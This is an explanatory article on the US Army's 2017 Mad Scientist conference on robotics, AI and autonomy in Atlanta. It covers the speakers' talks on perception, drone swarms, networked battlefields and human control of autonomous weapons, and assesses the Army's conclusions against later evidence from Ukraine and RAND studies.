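# The US Army's 2017 Mad Scientist conference on robotics, artificial intelligence and autonomy

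## Why the Army held the conference and how it was run

The US Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) held a conference on robotics, artificial intelligence and autonomy in Atlanta on 7 and 8 March 2017, jointly with the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the applied research arm of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Officers, Army scientists, academics, company researchers, a futurist and a novelist discussed how these technologies might change land warfare between 2030 and 2050. The conference was part of the Mad Scientist Initiative, a small TRADOC programme that collects ideas about future war from people outside the Army. The U.S. Army (2018) counted three such conferences and two crowdsourcing exercises in 2017.

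### TRADOC and the Mad Scientist Initiative

TRADOC trained the Army's soldiers, developed its leaders and wrote its doctrine, the official guidance on how units fight. It also did much of the Army's thinking about future wars. The Army closed TRADOC in September 2025, after 52 years, as Borgeson reported in *Turning the page* (2025), and a new Transformation and Training Command took its place.

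TRADOC's intelligence staff, known as G-2, ran the Mad Scientist initiative. G-2 studied the "operational environment", meaning the conditions, opponents and technologies that Army forces will meet, in this case decades out, whereas a fighting unit's intelligence staff studies the enemy in front of it. TRADOC's *Insights from 2015 Mad Scientist Conferences* describes the conferences as part of that continuous study, intended to examine how science and technology will affect armed conflict.

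Accounts of the initiative's origin differ. GovCIO Media's *Who Are the Army's Mad Scientists?*, an early 2018 article based on interviews with the director, Lee Grubbs, and the deputy director, reports that the programme ran from 2000 to 2010, lapsed because of the constant deployments to Iraq and Afghanistan, and restarted in 2015. The National Academies' *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026) traces it to the 9/11 Commission, which named a lack of imagination as one of the weaknesses behind the attacks. The commission did not report until 2004, so the two accounts cannot both be entirely correct.

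A Mad Scientist seminar took place in August 2008, and the blog Polizeros quoted its summary in January 2009. The summary warned that individuals would be able to make lethal biological agents in their kitchen sinks. It then listed a solution to the energy crisis and ready food and fresh water for all among the "most likely results" after 2030.

After the relaunch, the team of five, according to GovCIO Media, held conferences on disruptive technology, soldiers' physical and mental performance, megacities and the security environment of 2050. The team has outlasted its parent command, and in April 2026 Small Wars Journal's *Army Mad Scientist Laboratory Launches New Virtual Speaker Series* (2026) announced a new series of online talks. Alexander Kott, who had spoken in Atlanta nine years earlier, gave the first.

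### Why ask outsiders about 2050

An army buys equipment slowly and keeps it for decades, so it has to commit to technologies long before anyone can test whether they were the right choice. Grubbs described the purpose as lining up requirements and funding ahead of a trend. He told GovCIO Media that the Army sought outside expertise because "the majority of this knowledge is outside the Department of Defense".

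The Association of the United States Army (AUSA), an advocacy group for the service, made a more psychological argument. AUSA's *The Mad Scientist Initiative* (2016) presents the conferences as a cure for blind spots and groupthink, and above all for the neglect of "black swans", Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for events that look improbable beforehand and have outsized effects. It adds the practical advantage that the partner universities share the cost.

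*'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots* (Kimmons, 2017) quotes two Army speakers in Atlanta on the need for the conference. Lieutenant General Kevin Mangum, TRADOC's deputy commander, wanted to learn "what's in the realm of the possible". Augustus Fountain, a deputy chief scientist in the Army's research and technology office, said scientists are great at developing technology but sometimes need a larger community to understand its "second and third order impacts".

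Outsiders did hold most of the knowledge about robots and machine learning, but nobody knows much about 2050, and people who build good robots have no special record of predicting what armies will do with them thirty years later. This weakens the argument for inviting them, though there is still a decent case for a mixed group. The National Academies' committee considered diverse experience a key to useful forecasting, and found that Mad Scientist was apparently the only Army effort of its kind that achieved it. The two other Army futures programmes it examined admitted only Army personnel. It is less clear how much a mixed audience learns. Hardy (2016), in *Mad Scientist With a Crystal Ball*, reported that participants found the August 2016 conference on 2050 either enlightening or confusing.

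### Multi-Domain Battle

In early 2017 the Army wanted people to work on Multi-Domain Battle, a concept for fighting at once on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Its predecessor, AirLand Battle, became doctrine in 1982 and dealt mainly with land and air. Since the Cold War, American planners had grown used to assuming superiority everywhere. The Army and Marine Corps gave up that assumption in a joint white paper, *Multi-Domain Battle* (2017). An enemy with dense air defences, long-range missiles and electronic warfare could keep American aircraft at a distance and disrupt the networks that ground troops depend on. The white paper proposed combining forces from several domains to open "temporary windows of superiority" and act while they lasted. *Multi-domain battle maximizes capabilities, improves interoperability* (Vergun, 2017) gives the example of howitzers on land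 protecting American ships by firing at enemy vessels.

The white paper came out on 24 February, according to Defense News' *It doesn't take a missile to shoot down a drone* (2017), eleven days before the Atlanta meeting opened. TRADOC regarded the paper as a starting point and, in the U.S. Army's *Multi-Domain Battle Frequently Asked Questions*, asked academics, think tanks and the general public to help develop the concept. The white paper covered 2025 to 2040, and the conference, subtitled "Visioning Multi Domain Battle in 2030-2050", extended the end date by ten years.

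### What "autonomy" means

A robot that a soldier steers by radio stops being useful when the enemy jams the signal, so an army that expects jamming has reason to want robots that can operate on their own for a while.

The word "autonomy" had no agreed definition in 2017. A workable definition is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. Under remote control, a person makes every choice and the machine executes it. Automation is harder to distinguish from autonomy. The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by the Defense Science Board, a group of independent advisers to the Secretary of Defense, distinguishes them by whether a system must follow fixed rules. Systems whose rules "permit no deviations are automated, but they are not autonomous", the board wrote, in a passage quoted in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016).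 An autonomous system must be able to put together different courses of action and choose among them, using the information it has about the world.

A supply truck is remotely controlled if a soldier drives it from a handset. It is automated if it follows a programmed route and stops whenever something blocks the road. It has some autonomy if it works out a detour and decides whether to take it or wait.

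Army planners treated autonomy as a sliding scale. TRADOC's *RAS Strategy* (2016), a draft of the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy, which the Army released on the conference's second day, defines autonomy as the level of independence that humans grant a system for a given task in a stated environment. The scale runs from a tethered machine through wireless remote control and semi-autonomous functions to full autonomy. Most of the ground robots and drones of 2016 fell between remote control and semi-autonomy. The draft also distinguishes a human "in the loop", who makes the final decision on whether the machine proceeds, from a human "on the loop", who can step in while it works. Its example of the first is lethal systems, and its example of the second is automated vehicles.

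The same machine sometimes falls into different categories under the board's definition and the Army's. A drone that flies home along a fixed list of waypoints might be "semi-autonomous" on the Army's scale but merely automated by the board's test. Whether a prediction about "autonomous systems" in 2040 comes true can therefore depend on which definition the speaker meant.

### Two days in Atlanta

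In the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Georgia Tech Hosts Mad Scientists for U.S. Army Symposium* (2017), Grubbs said the team chose the venue because it wanted to work with leading institutions in each subject, and Georgia Tech "seemed like a natural connection" for robotics, AI and autonomy.

The first morning began with short addresses by Mangum; Stephen Cross, Georgia Tech's executive vice president for research; Fountain; and Robert Sadowski, the Army's chief roboticist. TRADOC's official agenda, *Mad Scientist 2017* (2017), then gave an hour to each of the following.

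| Day | Speaker | Affiliation | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Zsolt Kira | Georgia Tech Research Institute | Machine learning for sensors and perception |
| 7 March | Jaime Carbonell | Carnegie Mellon University | AI, machine learning and translation |
| 7 March | Brynt Parmeter, Eric Forsythe, Suresh Sitarman | Panel | Manufacturing as a competitive edge |
| 7 March | August Cole | Atlantic Council | Fiction as preparation for future conflict |
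| 7 March | Charles Pippin | Georgia Tech Research Institute | Swarms of unmanned aircraft |
| 7 March | Juliane Gallina | IBM Watson | "Arsenal of the Mind" |
| 8 March | James Canton | Institute for Global Futures | Convergence of future technology |
| 8 March | Magnus Egerstedt | Georgia Tech | Robotics and human-robot interaction |
| 8 March | Nahid Sidki | SRI International | Robotics and sensors |
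| 8 March | Paul Scharre | Center for a New American Security | Unmanned and autonomous systems |
| 8 March | Gary Ackerman | University of Maryland | Non-state groups and emerging technology |
| 8 March | Alexander Kott | Army Research Laboratory | "The Network is the Robot" |
| 8 March | Louis Mazziotta | Army armament research centre | AI and machine learning in defence |

The organisers had promised to look outside the Army, and only two of the twelve solo speakers worked for it. Three came from the host university. Cole, co-author of the war novel *Ghost Fleet*, got as much time as any roboticist. No speaker was listed as a lawyer or an ethicist, although Scharre's subject raised the question of weapons that choose their own targets. The schedule also left little room for disagreement. Apart from the manufacturing panel, speakers presented one at a time, and the closing remarks and summing-up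 shared a half hour at the end of the second day.

More than 100 people registered and attended, including visitors from NATO, South Korea and several European countries, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute. More than 200 others were watching online at any given time, and some joined in through live chat rooms. People attended Mad Scientist events in person by invitation, and the deputy director, Allison Winer, said the team built the audience "from the ground up". Because the talks were unclassified, the team streamed them publicly and planned to post the recordings afterwards.

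The organisers also set up a robotics "petting zoo", where attendees could see autonomous vehicles and other machines up close. IBM staff showed how Watson, the company's question-answering system, parsed ordinary speech and detected the sentiment behind it. Georgia Tech researchers were working on a robot that swings by its arms above a field to monitor the plants, and on a 25-pound unmanned helicopter that could carry up to 65 pounds.

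### Technology wargaming and the limits of the format

At 8:35 on the first morning, Aaron Chan, from the office of the Assistant Secretary of the Army for Acquisition, Logistics and Technology, had ten minutes for "Technology Wargaming". The title suggests a formal method, but neither day's schedule lists a game after it.

Chan was probably introducing an online game. His office funded one called SciTech Futures, built by the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies. In one edition, from 20 to 25 June, players posted ideas about the future, turned them into concepts for new technologies, improved or challenged one another's concepts, and bid on their favourites in an in-game marketplace. Analysts then ranked the submissions, and artists and writers developed the best ones. The organisers told players that the results would guide later wargames and help shape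 more than $2 billion in annual research spending. The game was held online to involve more people. The institute's *Futures Overview* (2021) argues that in-person wargames and brainstorming do not scale, and that a crowd supplies more ideas to analyse.

The link to Chan's ten-minute slot is circumstantial, since the agenda gives only his name and the title. But Fountain, who worked in the same office's research and technology branch, told the Atlanta audience, "We need your help in envisioning the role of robotics and artificial intelligence". The game's invitation used very similar wording.

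Players in the SciTech Futures marketplace bid on concepts they liked, so a high price showed that a concept was popular with the sort of person who signs up for such a game. A prediction market looks a little similar, but its traders buy contracts that pay out if some event happens, so the price works as a rough probability. The marketplace would not have produced a forecast even if everyone in the hall had played. The National Academies' committee noticed that many Army presenters seemed to consider wargaming their most important forecasting tool, and objected that a conventional wargame only explores how forces might respond to a scenario somebody has already supplied. Several experts told the committee that such games work only for near-term technology, because the uncertainties further out are too large.

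The conference consisted of lectures, questions and conversation. These can produce informed opinion and raise questions that Army planners had not considered. They also help people meet, which Grubbs seems to have valued as much as anything. He called his team "connective tissue" between experts and the people in the Defense Department who needed them. TRADOC's commander, General David Perkins, did not ask for more. Army News Service's *'Mad Scientists' Consider the Security Environment of 2050* (2016) reported that he told participants at the August 2016 conference to describe the future, not to predict it.

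Testing a forecast would require each speaker to name an event precise enough to check, set a date and give a probability. Someone would then have to keep the forecasts and score them years later. The Atlanta agenda has no session for this. In a later MilitarySpot article, Mad Scientist staff described their goal as being "less wrong than our adversary". That is a sensible goal, but without recorded probabilities the Army cannot tell how wrong its own forecasts were or whether an adversary's were worse.

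## What the speakers said about robots, AI and autonomous weapons

The technical talks began with perception, because a robot that cannot tell a truck from a bush is of little use without a human operator. Zsolt Kira, who led the machine learning group at the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), spoke first.

### Perception and learning

Nobody can write rules that identify a truck from every angle, in fog, or half hidden behind a wall, so machine learning has the computer learn from examples. In 2017 the favoured method was deep learning, which passes an image through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and sends the result to the next layer. During training the computer compares the final answer with the correct label, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training on enough labelled pictures,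 the network can usually recognise trucks that were not in them. *Ground Robotics*, a set of slides by Paul Scharre for another 2017 conference, said the method combined cheap parallel processors, big data and deep neural networks.

Kira worked on combining different kinds of sensor in one network, according to the speaker biographies in US Army Mad Scientist's *Robotics, Artificial Intelligence, and Autonomy* (2017). A camera records colour and texture but measures distance poorly. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, measures distance well but records no colour, so a network that receives both can use each to fill gaps in the other. Georgia Tech researchers were also combining lidar with a drone to map an area and look for changes in it, including changes in people's walking habits, the Georgia Tech Research Institute reported. A patrol could use such a map to check whether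 anyone had dug up a road overnight.

Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon, who founded the university's Center for Machine Translation in 1986, spoke on "AI and Machine Learning/Translation". One of his inventions, maximal marginal relevance, ranks search results by how well they match the question and marks down those that repeat results higher up the list. This spares an intelligence analyst from reading the same information repeatedly. Juliane Gallina, who since 2011 had led IBM's work on adapting Watson for national security customers, called her talk "Arsenal of the Mind". The last talk in the official agenda, US Army Mad Scientist's *Robotics, AI, & Autonomy* (2017), was "Potential Applications in Defense Today and Tomorrow" by Louis Mazziotta, a software engineer at the Army's armament research centre.

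All of this depends on training data, and armies may not have the right kind. For example, there are plenty of street photographs but few of an enemy's newest vehicle under camouflage netting. In his slides for the Atlanta conference, *Science and Technology (S&T)*, Fountain (2017) asked whether militarily relevant sources of big data existed, and how anyone would validate algorithms trained on them.

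### Swarms

Charles Pippin of GTRI spoke on swarms of unmanned aircraft, which coordinate by shared rules instead of each having a separate pilot. He had led the design of the algorithms for LOCUST (Low-Cost UAV Swarming Technology), a Navy research programme, and his biography mentions several field tests with thirty fixed-wing aircraft.

The LOCUST launcher fired small drones from tubes in quick succession. One model, the Coyote, weighed 12 to 14 pounds and could reach 85 knots, according to Defense One's *Day of the LOCUST* (2015). A parachute slowed it after launch, then its wings opened and an electric motor started. In flight, the drones shared information and adjusted to one another. In early 2015 nine drones flew in formation with complete autonomy, the Office of Naval Research's *LOCUST* (2015) reported. The Navy argued that hundreds of small drones would cost less than one tactical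 aircraft and that an enemy would have to find some way of dealing with them. Officials also promised that a human would always monitor the mission and be able to take over.

By May 2016 GTRI could launch a thirty-drone swarm from ten compressed-air launchers at one-second intervals, according to the Naval Postgraduate School, the Navy's graduate university in California. On 9 February 2017, less than four weeks before the conference, the two institutions flew their swarms against each other. Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* (2017) describes the test. Each team launched ten identical foam-winged aircraft running its own software, and two of the twenty dropped out with technical faults. The aircraft carried no weapons, so a computer on the ground worked out when one was in position to attack another. People sent only high-level commands, while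 safety pilots stood by. Over three sorties, each team won once and they tied once.

Pippin's team had tried its tactics first on a simulator running thirty times faster than real time, then on the flight hardware in a more detailed simulation, and then in the air. The flight test left out much of what makes combat hard. The aircraft got each other's positions from GPS and communicated over Wi-Fi, whereas a real opponent would not share its position and would probably jam both GPS and Wi-Fi. Georgia Tech expected onboard cameras and radar to supply the positions in future, which again raises the perception problem that Kira was working on.

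### How robots agree, and why people struggle to steer them

Magnus Egerstedt, who directed Georgia Tech's robotics institute, also worked on coordination. US Army Mad Scientist's file list, *Robotics, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, gives the title of his conference slides as "Control of Multi-Robot Systems: From Formations to Human-Swarm Interactions". He had used the same title for a 2015 seminar, which would present a systematic way of getting from local rules to global behaviour, according to the abstract in GRASP's *Control of Multi-Robot Systems* (2015).

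The field's standard starting point is the consensus rule, which Egerstedt (2017), in *Control and Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems*, slides for a different talk that year, worked through at length. Suppose some robots want to meet but have no map and no leader. Each can measure only how far away its neighbours are. At every step each robot moves a little towards all the neighbours it can see:

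x_i(new) = x_i + e × the sum of (x_j − x_i)

Here x_i is the robot's own position, x_j is a neighbour's position, and e is a small number that sets the step size. For example, with e = 0.1, three robots could be on a line at 0, 3 and 9, where they can all see one another.

| Old position | Sum of differences | Move | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 + 9 = 12 | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −3 + 6 = 3 | +0.3 | 3.3 |
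| 9 | −9 − 6 = −15 | −1.5 | 7.5 |

The average position stays at 4 after the step, because any two robots pull on each other equally and in opposite directions. Every further step shrinks the gaps by 30 per cent. After ten steps the outer robots, which began 9 apart, are about 0.25 apart and closing in on 4, although none of them calculated that average. If the step size e is above one third, these robots overshoot the meeting point, and above two thirds they swing further apart with each step.

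The same rule produces formations. Each robot subtracts its assigned place in the pattern from its current position and applies the rule to the result, so the group forms the pattern without a location set in advance.

According to Egerstedt's slides, this works only if the network is connected, meaning that information can pass from any robot to any other, directly or through others. More links make agreement faster but require the robots to send more data. If the two outer robots in the example can see only the middle one, the slowest-shrinking part of the disagreement shrinks by 10 per cent a step instead of 30. If jamming cuts off the robot at 9, the other two meet at 1.5 and it stays at 9.

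A robot that breaks the rule does more damage than one that drops out. If the robot at 9 keeps transmitting but doesn't move, the other two end up at 9 as well. In the Robohub interview *Multi-Agent Systems and Human-Swarm Interaction with Magnus Egerstedt* (2015), Egerstedt said the field clearly did not yet understand how to detect broken or malicious robots. This would be a serious concern for an army, since an enemy can capture a drone.

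After a user study, he wrote on a slide, in capital letters, that people are "really bad at controlling swarms of robots". He told Robohub that an operator can steer a group by controlling one robot as its leader, but only up to about four or five robots. With more than that, people lose track of how pushing one robot affects the rest.

Egerstedt's alternative came partly from sheepdogs, which push at the edge of a flock rather than steering individual sheep, and partly from a tractor manufacturer that asked how a farmer should use an iPad to control ten small driverless tractors. He proposed that the farmer mark areas of interest on a map. Each robot covers the ground nearer to it than to any other robot, and moves towards the centre of that patch, with the marked areas given more weight. When the farmer's finger moves on the map, the robots rearrange themselves. The person commands the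 team as a whole, while the software decides which robot goes where.

### Kott's networked battlefield

Alexander Kott, who headed the Army Research Laboratory's network science division, called his talk "The Network is the Robot". The title fits an idea he had been developing in print for two years.

In March 2015 he had helped bring together about thirty scientists, officers and futurists, including Scharre, for a workshop in Maryland on ground combat in 2050. *Visualizing the Tactical Ground Battlefield in the Year 2050* (Kott, Alberts and colleagues, 2015) describes an exercise in which participants had to imagine falling asleep in 2015 and waking in the middle of a battle 35 years later. The organisers compared this to someone falling asleep in 1881 and waking in 1916 to machine guns, long-range artillery and aircraft, but still finding at least half of what he sees familiar. Participants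 also had to explain why each development they chose was likely and what an opponent might do about it.

*War of 2050* (Kott, Alberts and Wang, 2015) describes a future battlefield with both physical robots and "cyberbots", which are programs running on the battlefield's computers. The physical robots would range from insect-sized machines to troop transports, and would include munitions that hunt in "wolf packs". A cyberbot might assign sensors to a task, check and combine their reports, pass the result to a commander and coordinate an action with physical robots. Each machine would do only a small part of the work, and the network could reorganise itself if it lost one. *The Internet of Battle Things* (Kott, Swami and West, 2016), published three months before the Atlanta conference, extended the idea to "multitudes of intelligent things" working with one another and with soldiers.

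The workshop expected this network to make forces very hard to hide in war. Deception would therefore become essential, and the side that could extract true information while feeding its enemy falsehoods would have the decisive advantage. The network would also give an attacker many places to strike. A force that depends on shared information can be defeated without losing many machines if its robots act on false information. A year after the conference, Kott (2018) wrote in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* that the AI of the day did not yet deal well with the problems such a network would face.

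Kott and his co-authors expected weapons to stay under human control because they assumed that the combatants of 2050 would obey a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. They admitted, however, that nobody could know what position other countries would take by then.

### Algorithms, trust and factories

Fountain complained in his slides that algorithms are not "sexy" and are hard to sell as a programme, although everything else depends on them. Kimmons quotes him telling the audience that "the slickest platform in the world" will not work without the right algorithms. This is a believable account of how defence money gets spent, since a robot is easier to show off than its path-planning code.

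Robert Sadowski, the Army's chief roboticist, proposed building an "app store" for robots, based on the Robot Operating System, a widely used collection of software for building robots. Soldiers could then get new robot abilities much sooner, as software updates. The proposal depends on different robots sharing enough software to run the same programs.

Nahid Sidki, who ran the robotics centre at the research institute SRI International, was mainly concerned with trust. In SRI's *The Mad Science behind Autonomy and AI in the Military*, his account of the talk, he says that most industrial robots are fixed in place and do one job, such as welding. He thought the technology was mature enough to take them "out of the cage" to work beside people. Military robots already handled bomb disposal, but units did not include them in exercises, so soldiers had little chance to build trust in them as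 they do with one another. He said that machines could beat people at chess but could not apply what they had learned to anything else. He wanted robots to recognise their own limits. In a team cleaning an office, for example, a robot without a gripper would leave fiddly objects to another robot.

A panel on "The Competitive Edge of Manufacturability" discussed production. Its members included Brynt Parmeter, a retired infantry colonel who ran workforce training at NextFlex, a manufacturing institute for flexible electronics.

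In *Ground Robotics*, Scharre had doubts about the Army's whole robotics strategy. He asked whether the Army had funded it, and whether it could field exoskeletons in the 2020s with no active programme to develop them. He also suspected that the strategy was too timid in places. He suggested that treating robots only as support for human formations might repeat the old mistake of treating tanks only as support for infantry.

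### Opponents and imagination

Gary Ackerman, who studied unconventional weapons at START, the University of Maryland's terrorism research centre, spoke about non-state groups. START's *AI, Drones, CRISPR and 3-D Printing* summarises a lecture he gave on the same subject seven weeks later, which described two opposite errors. One is to imagine terrorists as Bond villains who can casually build doomsday weapons, when most terrorists have usually copied old tactics and weapons. The other, which he thought might be even more hazardous, is to assume that terrorists will never master anything new, although several groups have done so.

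Ackerman's point about imitation is less reassuring for drones than it would be for synthetic viruses, for example. The Naval Postgraduate School built its swarm from off-the-shelf components and open-source software, so a group that couldn't invent such a system could still copy much of it.

August Cole's talk, "Death of the White Paper", was about how science fiction, video games and film can help people understand and prepare for future conflict. Cole directed a project on this at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and had edited a collection of stories, *War Stories From the Future*. Kott's sleeper who wakes in 2050 is a small example of the same technique. A fiction writer has to decide what a soldier sees and does next, while a policy paper can stay vague. But a vivid story can make an unlikely future feel probable.

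James Canton, a futurist who advised companies and governments, spoke on "Convergence of future technology". The NDU WMD Center, a research centre at the National Defense University, defines convergence as the integration of new, quickly advancing technologies that enable one another. Swarms are a fair example because they need cheap aircraft, small computers, radio links and good algorithms.

### Who decides to fire

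Sadowski told the conference that humans would remain in charge of any decision to kill. He ruled out "unmanned Terminator robots" on the battlefield, Kimmons reported. Sadowski said soldiers would have to guard even the automated convoys the Army was testing, in which driverless trucks follow a leader, because "you don't put treasure on the road without some sort of security".

Scharre was less sure that this would last. He had led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. US Army Mad Scientist's file list titles his Atlanta slides "The AI Revolution: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of War". The *Ground Robotics* slides from the same year set out his argument about weapons in detail.

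He began by rejecting the single sliding scale of autonomy that Army planners used. In his view, the word covers three separate things: how much a human supervises the machine, how sophisticated the machine is, and what task it performs. The task matters most, since a landmine raises a moral question that a toaster does not, although both are simple automatic devices.

Weapons that choose their own targets already existed. At least thirty countries had defensive systems such as Patriot, a missile battery that can engage incoming threats by itself while people supervise. Israel had sold several countries the Harpy, a drone that loiters over an area and attacks radars it finds. Scharre thought no AI would match the breadth and flexibility of human judgement for the foreseeable future, and he favoured teams of humans and machines. But he said a military might still let a machine act without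 a human, either because it has to act faster than a person can or because it has lost contact with its operator.

A drone swarm illustrates the first reason. A Coyote at top speed covers a kilometre in about 23 seconds. If thirty arrive together and the defender first detects them at that distance, a person who must approve every shot separately has less than a second for each, however well trained they are.

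Scharre called this problem the "Terminator dilemma". Building such weapons looks like a bad idea on legal, ethical and safety grounds, but an enemy with fewer scruples might gain a decisive advantage from them. He quoted Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, on rivals whose machines make faster decisions: "even if they're bad, how would we respond?" Scharre also gave reasons for caution. He found nothing in the laws of war that requires a human to make the decision, but those laws bind only humans, and an officer cannot simply pass a moral judgement to an engineer. He cited the 2003 incidents in which Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft, and the 2010 "flash crash" on Wall Street, as examples of the harm automated systems can do before people react.

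Sadowski described what the Army intended, and Scharre asked whether it could keep to that intention against an opponent who did not share it, so the two did not directly contradict each other. Fountain's slides cover both sides of this problem. One of their three concepts, "Decide Faster," aims to overwhelm an enemy with speed, and his closing questions include how much decision-making the Army was willing to hand over to AI.

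Scharre made the stronger argument. Sadowski's assurance is plausible for convoys, and for attacks that leave time for someone to look at the target. It is much less plausible for defence against a swarm, or for a drone that has lost its radio link, and the Army expected its enemies to create both situations. Egerstedt's results weaken it further, because they show that people cannot follow individual robots in a large group even outside combat. At that speed and scale, people can control the machines only by setting limits beforehand on where they may go, what they may attack and for how long. Scharre asked in his slides how specific a commander's knowledge of the targets must be before an order setting such limits counts as a human decision, but he did not answer.

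## What the Army concluded about land warfare to 2050, and how it has held up

The Army wrote up the conference in a technical report, which appeared on its file-sharing site on 5 June 2017, according to US Army Mad Scientist. The full text is hard to find elsewhere, so the best guide to the Army's conclusions is a short summary the Army published in January 2018.

The summary reduces two days of talks to one sentence, which concludes that everything in the future operational environment will be "smart, connected and self-organizing", that humans and AI "must co-evolve", and that people teamed with AI will be "the best instantiation of general intelligence" for supporting commanders.

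The sentence contains no reasons, dates or measures, so the conclusions are hard to test. TRADOC's *The Operational Environment and the Changing Character of Future Warfare* gives some indication of timing, calling 2035 to 2050 the "Era of Contested Equality" and predicting "dramatic, almost revolutionary changes" in warfare during those years. Slow progress by 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the conclusions, though a trend in the wrong direction would count against them more.

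### Smart, connected and self-organizing

In *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, Kott and Stump (2019) imagined intelligent machines fighting in teams alongside soldiers. For example, a sensor on a parked truck might detect an enemy drone and transmit its position, and the network would pick a gun that was close enough and had ammunition. If a shell destroyed that gun, another would take over without a new order.

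A weapon can have one of the three qualities without the others. A missile smart enough to recognise tanks may need no connection after launch, and a drone steered by radio is connected without being very smart. An enemy can jam or locate anything that transmits, and if armies kept relying on simple, silent equipment for that reason, the claim that "all things" will have all three qualities would be wrong.

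The war in Ukraine offers evidence for and against the Army's conclusions. By 2025 the two armies were using millions of small drones a year, and drones watched the front so closely that vehicles near it could rarely move without risking attack. Ukrainian units also shared sightings on common digital maps, a good fit with the Army's description of future land warfare as "connected."

The war in Ukraine fits "self-organizing" badly. Most attack drones had their own pilot, who steered by video. When jamming began to cut the video link, one popular remedy was a fibre-optic cable, kilometres long, that unspooled behind the drone. The Army's own scale of autonomy starts with a tethered machine, so this was a return to its lowest level. Another remedy was software that kept the drone on its target for the last stretch, after the pilot had chosen it. Some Ukrainian units had also begun to fly small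 groups of drones that worked out among themselves when to strike, once people had chosen the target area. A drone on a cable still needs its own pilot, so an army short of pilots has good reason to switch to software as it improves.

Another argument for swarms is that greater numbers can defeat better quality. Burdette (2026) and six co-authors at RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, make this argument in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. In one of their examples, as described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, 300 robotic fighters lose to 950 cheaper ones, even though each of the 300 is nine times as lethal as an opponent.

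The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, extra numbers help twice: they add firepower, and they spread the enemy's fire over more targets. A force's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers:

Superior force: 9 × 300² = 810,000

Cheaper force: 1 × 950² = 902,500

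The square root of the difference gives the number of survivors, about 304 of the cheaper aircraft. Three times the numbers offsets nine times the quality, so 900 of the cheaper aircraft would be evenly matched with 300 of the better ones.

The figure of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. The RAND team thinks a quality advantage against a sophisticated opponent probably can't get much larger. It also estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so 950 of the robots cost about as much as 202 J-20s. In the past, the side that relied on numbers had to spend more overall to make up for lower quality, but it may now be able to spend less.

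All this depends on the 950 fighting together. If they arrive in two waves of 475, the same formula predicts that the 300 will win with about 200 left. Cheap drones therefore need good coordination, which supports the Army's emphasis on connected, self-organizing machines. A jammer that can break up a swarm could also be worth more than a better fighter.

Participants in Kott's 2015 workshop had expected networks of sensors to make forces very hard to hide. The RAND team is less sure. It describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. The team expects these to work partly because combining many sensors' reports into a single picture is "NP-hard", meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns the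 worst cases and an approximate answer is often good enough. The team makes a better argument that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have.

The team is more hopeful about cyber defence. AI could write software with fewer flaws, which would help defenders more than attackers. But an enemy who took over the AI guarding a network would control the network too.

### Humans and AI "must co-evolve"

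Biologists use "co-evolution" for species that change in response to each other, as flowers and bees do. In an army, it would mean that engineers change the software after seeing how soldiers use it, while soldiers change their tactics, training and units to suit the software. According to SRI's account of his Atlanta talk, Sidki described something similar, with knowledge passing from people to machines and back. The Army's conclusion would be wrong if armies that bought the machines but left their units as they were fought just as well.

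The RAND team agrees with the Army and expects militaries that add AI to their existing methods to lose to those that rethink them, though this is a judgement from models and history, not an observed result. The war in Ukraine provides more direct evidence. Drone makers there often changed radios and software within weeks of hearing from front-line units, because Russian jamming changed quickly too. The enemy therefore adapts along with the soldiers and their machines, and an army that updates its robots once a year may fall behind however well its soldiers work with them.

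The Army has begun to try out mixed units. The U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* describes formations that combine soldiers with robotic vehicles, and infantry soldiers experimented with a robot dog in March 2024. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025) mentions a research programme on teaming people with autonomous systems. This work partly addresses Sidki's complaint that units left robots out of their exercises. But to find out whether reorganising helps, the Army would have to compare a reorganised unit with one that has the same robots but has not reorganised.

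People can also adapt to machines in harmful ways. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. The study did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may explain part of the drop. The result is still worrying for an army that expects jamming to cut off its AI during battle, and its soldiers would need to keep practising without the AI.

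### Commanders teamed with AI

The third conclusion had good support in 2017. In a 2005 online chess tournament, two amateurs with ordinary computers had beaten grandmasters who also had computers, apparently because the amateurs worked better with their machines. Sidki could also fairly say that a chess program's knowledge did not transfer to other tasks, so a person had to provide the broader knowledge. Both arguments are weaker now. Chess engines are so strong that a human partner adds little, and a single general-purpose AI model can write software, translate a document and draft a plan.

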